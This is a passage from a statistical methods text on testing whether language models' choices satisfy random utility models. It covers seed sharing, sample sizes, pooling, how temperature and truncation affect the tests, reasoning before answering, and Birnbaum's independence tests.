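In the second row, each seed makes the model choose either the first-listed laptop in all three pairs or the second-listed laptop in all three. Both patterns are cycles. In the third row, each seed produces the ranking ABC or its reverse, so the answers look transitive even though the model has no ranking. In the last row, the model picks each laptop exactly once per seed, and every frequency is exactly 0.5, which can make an indifferent model seem more regular than it is.

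Balancing the order does not always reduce the variation. If each choice in the cycle has a probability of 2/3, using ten shared seeds in both orders makes the standard error of the sum 22 per cent larger than using 20 independent draws per pair would. Song and colleagues combined both orders in this way, so seed sharing could have made their evidence look stronger or weaker, depending on the choice probabilities and the sampler.

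Ali measured the coupling by having Qwen2.5-7B answer 500 questions 100 times, using one seed for all the questions in each round. The shares of A, B, C and D answers varied between rounds 11.8 times as much as they did after he shuffled each question's answers across rounds. With a separate seed for every answer, the ratio was 1.03. The number of correct answers per round did not reveal the problem, because favouring one letter made some answers right and others wrong.

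Coupling can also affect longer answers. *Break Step* (2026) reports that at a temperature of 0.7, 7 per cent of texts from one small model shared their opening when the seed was reused, compared with 0.9 per cent with independent seeds. When replies differ in length, their final choices may come at different steps and so use different random numbers. This should weaken the coupling, but an experimenter shouldn't rely on it.

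*Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) deliberately reuses random numbers to make a model's replies more consistent with one another while keeping the correct distribution for each reply. In a random utility test, this added consistency would come from the sampler and would not be evidence about the model's preferences.

The experimenter can avoid this by using a different seed for every request, including requests for the same menu in a different order. To keep the experiment reproducible, the experimenter can generate all the seeds from one master seed and save the list. If a service does not accept seeds, its own random numbers are normally adequate. For data already collected with shared seeds, the experimenter can treat the responses from each seed as a cluster and resample whole clusters in the bootstrap. Ten seeds then give only ten independent units, and repeating a prompt with a seed already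 used adds almost no information.

### How many draws

The number of draws needed depends on how large a violation the experimenter wants to detect. The table assumes independent draws. Its last two columns describe a model that makes each choice in a cycle with probability 0.7, so the true sum is 2.1. The last column gives the approximate chance that a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level detects this violation.

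| Draws per pair | Standard error of one frequency at p = 0.5 | Standard error of the sum | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.251 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.177 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.079 | 35% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 81% |
| 2,000 | 0.011 | 0.018 | over 99% |

With 20 draws per pair, a test will usually miss a violation of this size, so a pass is weak evidence for the RUM. Larger violations can be detected with far fewer draws. An 80 per cent chance of detection takes about 43 draws per pair if the true sum is 2.3, and about 4,600 if it is 2.03.

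More draws from one prompt make the result more precise for that prompt only. Suppose a choice probability averages 0.5 over many reasonable wordings and has a standard deviation of 0.1 between them. If we use 2,000 draws from one wording to estimate the average, the standard error is about 0.10, almost all of it due to the choice of wording. If we split the same 2,000 draws evenly across 20 wordings, the standard error falls to about 0.025.

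Żatuchin analysed counts of the brands that three language models recommended when each answered 250 questions five times. Differences between combinations of model and question accounted for 83.8 per cent of the variance in these counts, and differences between repeated answers accounted for the other 16.2 per cent. Five repetitions therefore estimated each combination's average well enough to tell most combinations apart. But in his simulations, five answers per condition had only a 15 to 19 per cent chance of detecting a large effect between two conditions for one model and one question.

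These figures show that repetition can't replace a variety of questions, but they aren't evidence about wording, because the 250 questions asked about different things. The closest comparison used five versions of one question about gifts, and had too little data to determine how many repetitions it needed. The study also counts brands instead of choices, and its author is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method. A correction withdrew the first version's fixed recommendations because they rested on synthetic data. The current version recommends a pilot study to estimate both kinds of variation.

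Żatuchin also argues that repeated answers are not independent because they share a prompt and a model, and because each token depends on the ones before it. This objection is mistaken for a random utility test on one prompt, because separate requests share no state and the prompt is part of the condition being tested. The shared prompt matters only if the experimenter generalises to other prompts.

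### What pooling can hide

Pooling means averaging choice frequencies over prompts, option orders or other conditions before testing. If every menu has the same mix of conditions, pooling can turn failures into a pass, but it can't turn passes into a failure except through sampling error. The same is true of averaging over conversation histories.

The reason is that the set of RUM probabilities is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. Suppose one condition gives each ranking r a weight of w₁(r), and another gives it w₂(r). The average choice probabilities then come from the weights

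(w₁(r) + w₂(r)) / 2,

which also form a distribution over rankings. So if both conditions fit a RUM, their average does too.

Weak stochastic transitivity lacks this property, because the average of two conditions that satisfy it can violate it. The probabilities in the next table come from an example by Wasson and colleagues. The sum is P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A).

| Condition | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Sum |
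|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Holds | 1.6 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | Holds | 2.1 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Fails | 1.85 |

The second condition violates the triangle inequality, but the average satisfies it. Averaging therefore hid a RUM violation and created a violation of weak stochastic transitivity in the same data.

Wasson and colleagues found a case in which failures averaged to a pass. They asked five models, with reasoning turned off, which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. The researchers took existing one-sentence descriptions of the acts and arranged them in six blocks, from most to least severe. Each block had all 21 pairs of principles, and the models saw every pair in both orders, which gave 12 choice sets per model and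 60 in total.

The triangle inequalities are not a sufficient test for seven options, so a computer program tested the RUM directly. It searched for weights on the 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce all 21 probabilities in a set.

| Model | Sets that fit a RUM, out of 12 | Does the average of the 12 sets fit? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | Yes |
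| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | No |

Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a RUM, but when each model's sets were averaged, four of the five averages did. Those four averages also satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, and in all four, violations of physical care ranked as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the average did not match that from any individual set.

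Reversing the order within each pair had a large effect. Across the 30 combinations of model and severity block, it changed the RUM verdict in 5 and the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26. In one of Grok's blocks, physical care moved from the worst violation to the second least bad.

Wasson and colleagues call the agreement between the averages an aggregation artifact. Their data support the warning that an average can have structure that none of its parts has. But they averaged over severity blocks and presentation orders together, so the result does not show which of the two produced the passes. This matters because averaging over blocks combines different acts, while averaging over orders is a standard way to cancel position bias. The test also scored each set only as pass or fail, so a narrow miss counted as a failure.

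Averaging over orders can also hide a violation. Suppose that without position bias, a model would pick A over B, B over C and C over A 90 per cent of the time each, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 between the token scores. Suppose also that the first-listed option gets a bonus of 3. When the favoured option comes first, the gap is 5.2 and the model picks it 99 per cent of the time. When it comes second, the gap is −0.8 and the model picks it only 31 per cent of the time. The average is 0.65, so the three averages sum to 1.96, which is under the limit of 2, and the model passes. But if each order is tested separately, the model fails both tests. When the favoured option always comes first, the sum is 2.98. When it always comes second, the probabilities of the opposite choices (B over A, C over B and A over C) sum to 2.07.

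It is therefore best to test each prompt, order and labelling separately before testing their average. This requires enough draws in every condition, because 400 draws per pair spread over 20 wordings leave only 20 for each wording. An experimenter who can't collect more can use fewer wordings, or read the probabilities directly if the service provides them. If the experimenter tests only the average and the model passes, the result supports a claim about the mixture of conditions, but doesn't show that the model satisfies the RUM in any one of them.

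## Setting temperature and other decoding options

Fresh requests make the draws independent, but the decoding settings affect the choice probabilities. The same model can satisfy the RUM at one temperature and violate it at another. When the model answers with a single token, we can calculate exactly how this happens.

### Sampling a token adds noise to its score

Let uᵢ be the score that the network gives token i. At temperature T, the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

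P(i) = exp(uᵢ/T) / (sum of exp(uⱼ/T) over all tokens j).

Another way to draw from this distribution is to add T·Gᵢ to each score uᵢ, where the Gᵢ are independent random numbers, and take the token with the largest total. If the Gᵢ follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below g is exp(−e⁻ᵍ), this method selects each token with exactly its softmax probability.

The sampler that Ali describes shows why. It outputs the token with the largest pᵢ/Eᵢ, where pᵢ is the token's probability and Eᵢ its exponential random number. This is also the token with the smallest Eᵢ/pᵢ. We can think of Eᵢ/pᵢ as the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate pᵢ. When several such events race each other, the chance that one comes first is its share of the total rate. The rates here sum to 1, so token i wins with probability pᵢ. Taking logarithms doesn't change the winner, and

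ln(pᵢ/Eᵢ) = uᵢ/T − ln Eᵢ − a constant that is the same for every token.

The term −ln Eᵢ has the Gumbel distribution. Multiplying everything by T gives uᵢ + T·Gᵢ, minus a constant.

This is the logit model that the economist Daniel McFadden developed for human choices. Each option has a fixed utility, to which the chooser adds fresh Gumbel noise. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves the equivalence, with temperature as the size of the noise. An economist studying people has to assume a distribution for the noise and infer the utilities from choices. With an open model, the software generates the noise from a known distribution, and the researcher can read the scores directly.

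### Why the identity does not make the model's choices a RUM

The identity describes a choice between tokens in one prompt, whereas a random utility test compares choices across several prompts, each with its own scores. The identity holds for any choice probabilities above zero, because we can always take the logarithm of each probability as its score. Suppose a model picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Each choice fits the logit model, with a score gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. But no fixed scores a, b and c for the three options can produce all three gaps, since (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) is always zero and these gaps add up to about 6.6.

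*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested whether scores stay fixed when an option is added to the menu. Twelve models chose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. The researchers then added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the first two. If scores are fixed, the odds of choosing the first portfolio over the second should not change, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

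They summarised the change with an index that equals 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as they shift further. The models' averages ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a single comparison, an index of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and 0.920 means a factor of about 1.2. Scores therefore shift with the menu, and in some models they shift a lot.

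This rejects the logit model with fixed scores, but a RUM in the wide sense allows the odds to change if the new option takes more of its share from one option than the other. Suppose a model picks B over A only 0.1 per cent of the time. If the third portfolio takes 0.09 percentage points from B and nothing from A, the odds of A over B rise tenfold without breaking regularity. If A and B start out equal, the third portfolio would have to take 45 per cent of all choices to produce the same change, which is implausible for a portfolio worse than both. A large shift in the odds is therefore evidence against every RUM only when the original choice was fairly even and the added option is rarely chosen.

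### The power rule for one-token choices

With two options, the softmax formula gives odds of exp((u_A − u_B)/T) for A over B. At T = 1 the odds are exp(u_A − u_B), so

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T).

Halving the temperature squares the odds, and doubling it takes their square root. For example, a choice probability of 0.9 at T = 1 means odds of 9. At T = 0.5 the odds are 81 and the probability is 0.988. At T = 2 the odds are 3 and the probability is 0.75.

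This transformation leaves a probability of one-half unchanged and never reverses the order of two probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity depends only on which probabilities are at least one-half, and strong stochastic transitivity also depends on how the probabilities are ordered. Changing the temperature from one positive value to another therefore doesn't affect whether either condition holds. The transitivity measure in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* doesn't depend on the temperature either, because it records only which portfolio the model favours in each pair.

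The triangle inequality adds probabilities, so changing the temperature can change whether it holds. The table shows three sets of choice probabilities and the sum P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) at different temperatures.

| Probabilities at T = 1 | Greedy | T = 0.25 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 3 | 2.82 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 2 | 2.16 | 2.28 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
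| 0.7, 0.65, 0.4 | 2 | 2.05 | 1.93 | 1.75 | 1.63 |

The first row gives the probabilities of the agent with three equally weighted rankings. If a language model produces them with a single token, it satisfies the RUM at T = 1 and above and violates it at every lower temperature. In the second row, the model violates the RUM at every positive temperature below about 1.75 but satisfies it under greedy decoding. In the third row, it satisfies the RUM by a wide margin at T = 1 but violates it at T = 0.25.

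High temperatures eventually hide every violation, because all the probabilities approach one-half and the sum approaches 1.5. For low temperatures, it helps to write the triangle inequality in terms of the reverse choices:

P(C over A) ≤ P(B over A) + P(C over B).

Suppose the model usually picks A over B and B over C, so that the two probabilities on the right of the inequality, P(B over A) and P(C over B), are both below one-half. As the temperature falls, they shrink towards zero, and the smaller one shrinks faster. If P(C over A) is larger than both, it will eventually exceed their sum, and the inequality will fail. If P(C over A) is no larger than at least one of them, that remains true at every temperature, so the inequality always holds.

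Leaving aside exact ties, a model satisfies the triangle inequalities at every positive temperature if and only if it meets a condition psychologists call moderate stochastic transitivity. This means that whenever the model picks A over B and B over C, each more than half the time, it picks A over C with at least the smaller of those two probabilities. The condition lies between the weak and strong versions of stochastic transitivity, and every independent-noise model satisfies it. With up to five options and only pairwise menus, an experimenter can use it to tell from one set of probabilities whether the RUM verdict depends on temperature.

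Whether a model's choices satisfy regularity can also depend on temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 a model picks A over B 60 per cent of the time. When C is added to the menu, the shares are 55 per cent for A, 25 per cent for B and 20 per cent for C. Adding C lowers A's share, as regularity requires. At T = 0.5, adding C raises A's share from 69 to 75 per cent, which violates regularity. This happens because lowering the temperature increases the leading option's share more when its competitors split the remaining probability.

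### What greedy decoding removes

Under greedy decoding, every choice probability becomes 0 or 1, apart from exact ties. The sum around a cycle can then exceed 2 only if it is 3, which happens when the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Greedy decoding therefore turns the RUM test into a test for majority cycles. The agent with three rankings fails this test even though it satisfies the RUM, and the model in the second row of the table passes even though it violates the RUM at T = 1.

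It also makes repetition useless. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 2,000 requests provide no more information than one, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero.

Some studies fit random utility models to choices made at temperature zero. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven language models, with reasoning turned off, to choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities. They presented each sampled pair in both orders and fitted Thurstone's independent-noise model. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, which is good evidence that one ranking describes most of the choices. That was enough for the study's purpose. But unless a reply was unreadable, each pair could only score 0, one-half or 1, so the data do not show how often a model would pick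 each outcome when sampled. The noise in the fitted utility model accounts for choices that the ranking fails to predict, not random variation between repeated answers.

The same applies to *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), which fitted logit models to the hotel bookings of 28 language models at temperature zero. The language models differed in how consistently they responded to price and quality across 3,600 tasks. That consistency is useful to measure in a booking agent, but it is different from the consistency of repeated answers to one menu.

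Greedy decoding can also make a position bias look like indifference. If the bias outweighs the preference, the model picks the first-listed option in both orders, and each option gets half the choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measured how often this would happen in seven open models. Position never decided which portfolio the model favoured when one was better in both return and risk. It decided the choice in 14 per cent of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42 per cent of pairs designed to be about equally attractive.

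The power rule applies to each listing order separately, not to their average. In the earlier example, a model would pick each option in a cycle 90 per cent of the time, but the first-listed option gets a bonus of 3. The averages over both orders sum to 1.96 at T = 1, 1.75 at T = 0.5 and 1.5 under greedy decoding, so lowering the temperature hides the violation more thoroughly. Without the bonus, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 would have raised the sum from 2.7 to nearly 3.

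### Truncation can create a violation

Whether top-p truncation removes an option depends on the other options on the menu. After removing tokens, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose a model follows Luce's formula with fixed weights of 0.92 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.05 for C, and the experimenter sets p = 0.9.

- With only A and B on the menu, A has a probability of 0.92. This already reaches 0.9, so the software drops B, and the model never picks it.
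- When C joins the menu, the weights sum to 1.05, and the probability of A falls to 0.876. The software now needs B as well to reach 0.9. It keeps A and B, drops C, and rescales. The model then picks B 8 per cent of the time.

Adding C raises the probability of B from 0 to 0.08. This violates regularity, even though the language model's own probabilities come from the simplest kind of random utility model.

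Truncation can also break the triangle inequality. Suppose the three probabilities around a cycle are 0.9, 0.55 and 0.5. They sum to 1.95, so a RUM can produce them. Truncating at top-p = 0.9 raises the first to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the sum becomes 2.05, above the limit of 2.

The result can depend on whether the software applies temperature or truncation first. A probability of 0.95 at T = 1 falls to 0.81 at T = 2, so top-p at 0.9 keeps both options if temperature comes first but removes the less likely one if truncation comes first. Top-k truncation, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, does not affect a choice between two labels unless other tokens rank high enough to exclude one of them. But if it keeps only two tokens, it always removes the least likely option from a menu of three.

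*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* set top-p to 1 because truncation would break the equivalence between the softmax formula and the logit model.

High temperatures also move probability from the option labels to tokens that don't answer the question, because the softmax formula covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose two labels share 99 per cent of the probability equally, and 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 1 per cent equally. At T = 2, the labels together get only 31 per cent. Gu and colleagues found many unusable answers at a temperature of 10, but in the portfolio experiment Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability outside the menu even at T = 1. If the experimenter discards the unusable replies, the odds between two single-token labels still follow the power rule, but each usable choice takes more requests.

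### When the model reasons before it answers

Many models write out their reasoning before they choose. The probability of choosing A is then an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

P(A) = sum over r of P(r) × P(A, given r).

Temperature changes the probability of every token in the reasoning as well as the final choice. Because the software sharpens each token's distribution separately, the result generally differs from sharpening P(A) itself.

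Suppose a model opens its reasoning with "battery" (probability 0.3), "screen" (0.3) or "price" (0.4), and that the first two lead it to choose laptop A and the third leads it to choose laptop B. At T = 1 the model picks A 60 per cent of the time. At T = 0.5 the power rule gives 69 per cent, but the model actually picks A (0.09 + 0.09)/(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16), or 53 per cent, of the time. At T = 0.25 the figure is 39 per cent, and under greedy decoding the model always opens with "price" and picks B. Lowering the temperature has reversed the majority choice, so the result of even a weak stochastic transitivity test can depend on the temperature.

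The same thing can happen on a small scale when the model answers without reasoning, if several tokens count as the same answer. For example, a vocabulary may contain separate tokens for "A" with and without a leading space. If two tokens for label A have probabilities of 0.3 each and the only token for label B has 0.4, the figures are the same as for the three opening words. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* adds up the probabilities of all such variants after applying the temperature, which gives the correct choice probability at that temperature.

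Reasoning can also make the result of a RUM test less sensitive to temperature. Suppose a model first picks one of three criteria with equal probability, whatever the menu, and then always chooses the laptop that criterion ranks higher. The criteria rank the laptops ABC, BCA and CAB. The three criteria remain equally likely at every positive temperature, so the sum around the cycle stays at 2. If a model instead produced the same choice probabilities at T = 1 with a single token, its sum would rise to 2.4 at T = 0.5. Choice frequencies at T = 1 cannot distinguish these two models, so an experimenter who wants the result at another temperature must collect new choices at that temperature.

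More generally, the choices satisfy the RUM at every positive temperature if each criterion implies a fixed ranking and the probabilities of the criteria are the same for every menu. But a real model's probabilities for the criteria can change with the menu, because it processes the menu before it begins to reason. For example, it may be more likely to discuss battery life when the batteries differ.

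Token probabilities are also misleading when the model reasons before choosing. Once it has written "Battery life matters most, so the better choice is", the next token may be A with a probability of 0.999. That probability applies only to this reasoning, and in another run the model may reason differently and give B an equally high probability. To estimate the choice probability, the experimenter has to sample complete replies and count the final choices.

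Two experiments show that reasoning changes other features of a model's choices besides their randomness. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, four small models chose portfolios with and without explaining their reasoning first. When they reasoned, the estimated strength of their response to return and risk rose in all four, from 0.039 to 0.182 for Llama 3.1 8B. But estimated risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. The bias towards the first-listed portfolio grew in three models, and in Qwen3 8B it turned into a bias towards the second. For Llama it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 on the score scale, and a bias of 2.63 turns even odds into about 14 to 1.

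Kireyev compared five models' hotel choices with and without reasoning, at temperature zero. The table shows how many dollars each model would pay for one extra point in a hotel's review score out of ten, at a nightly rate of $250.

| Model | Answer only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 128 | 56 |
| Gemma2 9B | 70 | 37 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 1,020 | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 462 | 281 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 212 | 176 |

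All five models put less weight on review scores after reasoning. For four of them, the hotel's attributes also explained the choices less well, whereas responses in the portfolio experiment became sharper. If reasoning had changed only the amount of noise, the trade-off between price and quality would have stayed the same. An experimenter should therefore treat answers with and without reasoning as separate conditions and never mix them across menus.

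### Temperature checks on real choices

Few studies have tested how temperature affects a model's choices, and their checks, like the temperature sweep by Trhlik and colleagues, were not designed for random utility tests.

Kireyev repeated part of the hotel experiment at a temperature of 0.7 to test whether greedy decoding had caused some models to favour the first-listed hotel. At temperature zero, five of the 28 models had picked that hotel at least 88 per cent of the time. At 0.7, four of the five still picked it between 89 and 99 per cent of the time. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, fell from 98.5 to 52.2 per cent, but its choices became mostly random, with price and quality explaining very little of them.

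Two other models, used as controls, still preferred cheaper hotels, but the estimated effect of price changed from −1.59 to −1.42 in Qwen3 4B and from −1.33 to −2.51 in Gemma3 4B. Random noise in the choices would normally bring such an estimate closer to zero, so temperature noise alone probably doesn't explain the result for Gemma.

The check does not isolate the effect of temperature because it also added top-p truncation at 0.95 and top-k truncation at 40. If the software applied the temperature first, a model that would pick the first hotel 89 per cent of the time at T = 1 would have picked it every time in the check. Without top-p truncation, the four models' rates could have been up to five percentage points lower, so their position bias would still have been strong.

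Helzner (2026), in *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed, and Why It Did Not Travel*, varied temperature more systematically. GPT-4o wrote an assessment of each of several insurance claims, then chose one to forward for investigation. Helzner collected 300 choices at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1.5 and estimated GPT-4o's sensitivity, which is how sharply its choices favoured the claim with the highest expected utility according to a fitted model. Higher sensitivity means more consistent choices.

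The sensitivity fell by about 31 for each unit of temperature, with a 90 per cent interval from 8 to 66. The overall decline was clear, but temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7 gave nearly the same result, and the probability that sensitivity fell with every increase in temperature was only about 0.12.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not show the same decline. Anthropic's interface allowed temperatures only up to 1, so Helzner used five values in that range.

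| Temperature | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity | 74 | 55 | 77 | 74 | 57 |

The estimated slope for Claude was −3.6, with a 90 per cent interval from −54 to 39, which is wide enough to include the slope found for GPT-4o. Helzner puts the probability that GPT-4o has the steeper decline at 0.82, which is suggestive but leaves considerable doubt. The experiment therefore found no effect in Claude but did not rule one out.

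The power rule would make the sensitivity five times as high at 0.2 as at 1.0, but the two estimates are almost equal. There is good reason to think the rule does not apply here, because temperature affected the written assessments as well as the choice, and the sensitivity also reflects how well the fitted model predicts choices across different problems. If Claude was already nearly certain which claim to choose, temperatures between 0 and 1 would hardly have changed its answers. Helzner suggests that the same temperature setting may also produce different amounts of randomness in different providers' systems, and notes that the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

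### Which settings to use

For a general test of a model's choices, the best default is a temperature of 1 with no truncation (top-p set to 1 and top-k turned off) and no repetition penalties. These settings leave the network's probabilities unchanged, so the results can be compared with probabilities read directly from the model.

Training can sharpen a model's scores just as a lower temperature does, as the difference between Qwen3-8B and its base model on random digits suggests. Sampling at temperature 1 is therefore not a more fundamental measure of the model's preferences than sampling at other temperatures. To study how a deployed assistant behaves, the experimenter should use the assistant's actual settings, including any truncation, and limit the conclusion to those settings.

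If the model answers with one token and the service provides the token probabilities, the experimenter can calculate the result at every temperature from one set of probabilities. Reporting the range of temperatures at which the model violates the RUM is then more informative than reporting a single pass or fail.

This calculation is riskier with sampled frequencies. If a model picks B in 0 of 100 draws, its true probability could easily be 2 per cent, which would become 12.5 per cent at T = 2, but applying the power rule to the observed frequency would still give zero. New draws at the second temperature avoid this problem and check whether the service applies the setting as expected. For example, a one-token choice with a probability of 0.7 at T = 1 should have a probability of about 0.84 at T = 0.5, and 400 draws at each temperature are easily enough to detect that change. If the frequencies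 do not follow the power rule, possible causes include truncation, hidden reasoning or a service that ignores the setting.

When the model reasons before choosing, the experimenter should sample complete replies at each temperature of interest and use the same limit on reasoning length for every menu. Replies that reach the limit before naming an option count as unreadable.

The test can still be valid on a service that does not let users set the temperature, as long as the hidden settings are the same for every menu. The result then describes the service as offered, and the experimenter cannot tell how much of the randomness comes from the model's scores and how much from the sampler.

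A published test should state:

- the temperature, top-p, top-k and any repetition penalties, and whether the experimenter set them or accepted the defaults;
- whether the model reasoned before answering, and the limit on the length of its reasoning;
- whether the choice probabilities came from sampled replies or from token probabilities, and which tokens counted as each option;
- the share of replies or probability that fell outside the menu, for each menu;
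- the verdict at each temperature tested, with the choice probabilities for every menu and listing order, so that readers can apply the power rule where it holds.

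## Checking the draws for dependence and drift

Before testing choices against the RUM, an analyst can check whether they look i.i.d. A failed check in fresh-context data usually means there was a mistake in data collection, such as a shared seed or a model update halfway through, while in conversational data it may mean that earlier exchanges affected later choices.

### Five checks and their blind spots

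| Check | What the analyst computes | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation by lag | The correlation between answers one step apart, two steps apart and so on | Repetition, alternation and periodic patterns | Effects of one menu on another |
| Transition counts | How often each option follows itself and the other option | Repetition that is stronger for one option | Effects of anything before the last answer |
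| Runs test | The number of unbroken runs of one answer, compared with the number expected from the same answers in random order | Too few runs (repetition or drift) or too many (alternation) | Patterns that happen to have the expected number of runs |
| Early against late frequencies | The share of A in the first half and in the second | Steady drift | A change that reverses before the end |
| Variance between conversations | The variance of A's share across conversations, compared with the binomial value p(1 − p)/m for m answers each | Answers that agree, or balance out, within a conversation | A shift that is the same in every conversation |

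Checking autocorrelation only at lag one can miss dependence. If the answers repeat the pattern AABB indefinitely, the lag-one autocorrelation is about zero, and there are almost exactly as many runs as independent answers would give. But each answer is the opposite of the one two steps earlier, so the autocorrelation at lag two is −1.

The variance check is sensitive even to weak dependence. With 50 conversations of 20 answers each and p = 0.5, the binomial variance is 0.0125. If the answers are independent, the ratio of the observed variance to this value should be about 1, with a standard error of about 0.2. A within-conversation correlation of 0.05 would raise the ratio to nearly 2.

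Drift can look like dependence in most of these checks. In Birnbaum's example, a person repeatedly draws one marble from each of two urns and puts both back. Both urns are 20 per cent red for the first 50 rounds and 80 per cent red for the next 50. No draw affects another, but the two marbles will have the same colour in about 68 of the 100 rounds. If both urns had stayed 50 per cent red throughout, the colours would match in only about 50. A failed check therefore rejects the assumption that the draws are independent and have constant probabilities, but does not show which part is wrong.

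### One sequence worked by hand

Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, prints the choices of one participant in an experiment by Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober. The participant compared five gambles two at a time and saw every pair 20 times. For gambles 1 and 3, the answers, coded 0 and 1, were

0 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1

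The sequence contains 17 ones and three zeros, and all the zeros come in the first four answers.

Of the 19 transitions between consecutive answers, one goes from 0 to 0, two from 0 to 1, one from 1 to 0 and 15 from 1 to 1. The participant therefore chose 1 in 15 of the 16 cases after a 1, and in two of the three cases after a 0. The difference between these proportions, 0.27, estimates the lag-one autocorrelation. Its standard error for 20 answers is about 0.22, so the estimate is compatible with zero.

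For the runs test, the runs are 00, 1, 0 and the final sixteen ones, which makes four. The number expected in random order is

1 + 2 × 17 × 3 / 20 = 6.1.

There are 1,140 ways to place three zeros among 20 answers, and 84 of them give four runs or fewer. The probability of so few runs is therefore 7.4 per cent, which is suggestive but not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Ones make up 7 of the first 10 answers and all of the last 10. If the order were random, all three zeros would fall in the same half 21 per cent of the time. The difference between the first four answers and the rest would look far more striking, but choosing that split after seeing the data would invalidate the test.

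The variance check needs several conversations or sessions, so it doesn't apply to a single sequence.

None of these checks is conclusive for a single pair of gambles, but pooling the participant's ten pairs gives much more information. Ones make up 19 of the 40 answers in the first four rounds and 145 of the 160 after that.

### Two statistics that combine the pairs

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober asked whether people's choices fit a random utility model (RUM). Each of their 18 participants made 800 choices in one session. Cha and colleagues, a group that included Regenwetter, describe the design, which used three sets of five gambles, two with cash prizes and one with prizes such as music CDs and paperbacks. It also mixed in distractor gambles and put at least 23 other choices between two presentations of the same pair. Regenwetter's team then tested the triangle inequalities on the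 choice frequencies, treating repeated answers as i.i.d. The model failed significantly in only two of the 54 data sets, both from the same person.

Birnbaum objected in 2011 that the researchers had assumed two kinds of independence without testing either: that a person's answer to a pair does not depend on their earlier answer to the same pair, and that their choice between A and B does not depend on their choice between A and C. If either assumption fails, choice frequencies can satisfy the triangle inequality even when the choices are intransitive, as in the example of cycles that cancel out when averaged.

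A full test of independence would need far more data. Ten pairs have 1,024 possible response patterns, and a common rule of thumb asks for an expected count of at least five per pattern. That means 5,120 rounds, whereas the experiment had 20. Birnbaum therefore proposed two statistics for small samples:

1. Put the answers in a table with one row per round and one column per pair of gambles.
2. For every two rows, count the columns in which the answers differ. These are the preference reversals between the two rounds. In the data of the participant above, rounds 2 and 7 differ on seven of the ten pairs, and rounds 15 and 16 on none.
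3. The variance statistic is the variance of these counts.
4. For the correlation statistic, average the counts for rounds one apart, two apart and so on, and correlate the averages with the gap between rounds.
5. Shuffle the answers within each column separately, recompute both statistics, and repeat many times.

If the answers are i.i.d., every order within a column is equally likely, so the original table should look like the shuffled ones. If a person switches between different rankings, some pairs of rounds agree closely and others hardly at all, which increases the variance. If preferences change gradually, distant rounds differ more than neighbouring ones, which makes the correlation positive. The p-value for the variance is the share of shuffled tables with a variance at least as large as the original's, and the p-value for the correlation is the share with a correlation at least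 as far from zero. Birnbaum (2012) provides R code for the procedure in *iid test* and recommends 10,000 shuffles.

For the participant in the worked example, none of 100,000 shuffled tables had a variance as large as the real table's, and the correlation was 0.91. Birnbaum analysed one of the two cash sets and found a significant variance for four of the 18 participants and a significant correlation for six. Chance would produce about one of each. Eight participants had at least one significant result.

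The statistics also miss some patterns. Reordering whole rounds does not change the variance, so the variance contains no information about their order. And if a person switches at random between two rankings that disagree about only one pair, the columns are independent, so neither statistic can detect the switching.

### The reply and Birnbaum's answer

Cha and colleagues' main objections in 2013 were that the statistics had unknown error rates, that the results did not replicate within participants, and that the data passed an existing test of i.i.d. sampling.

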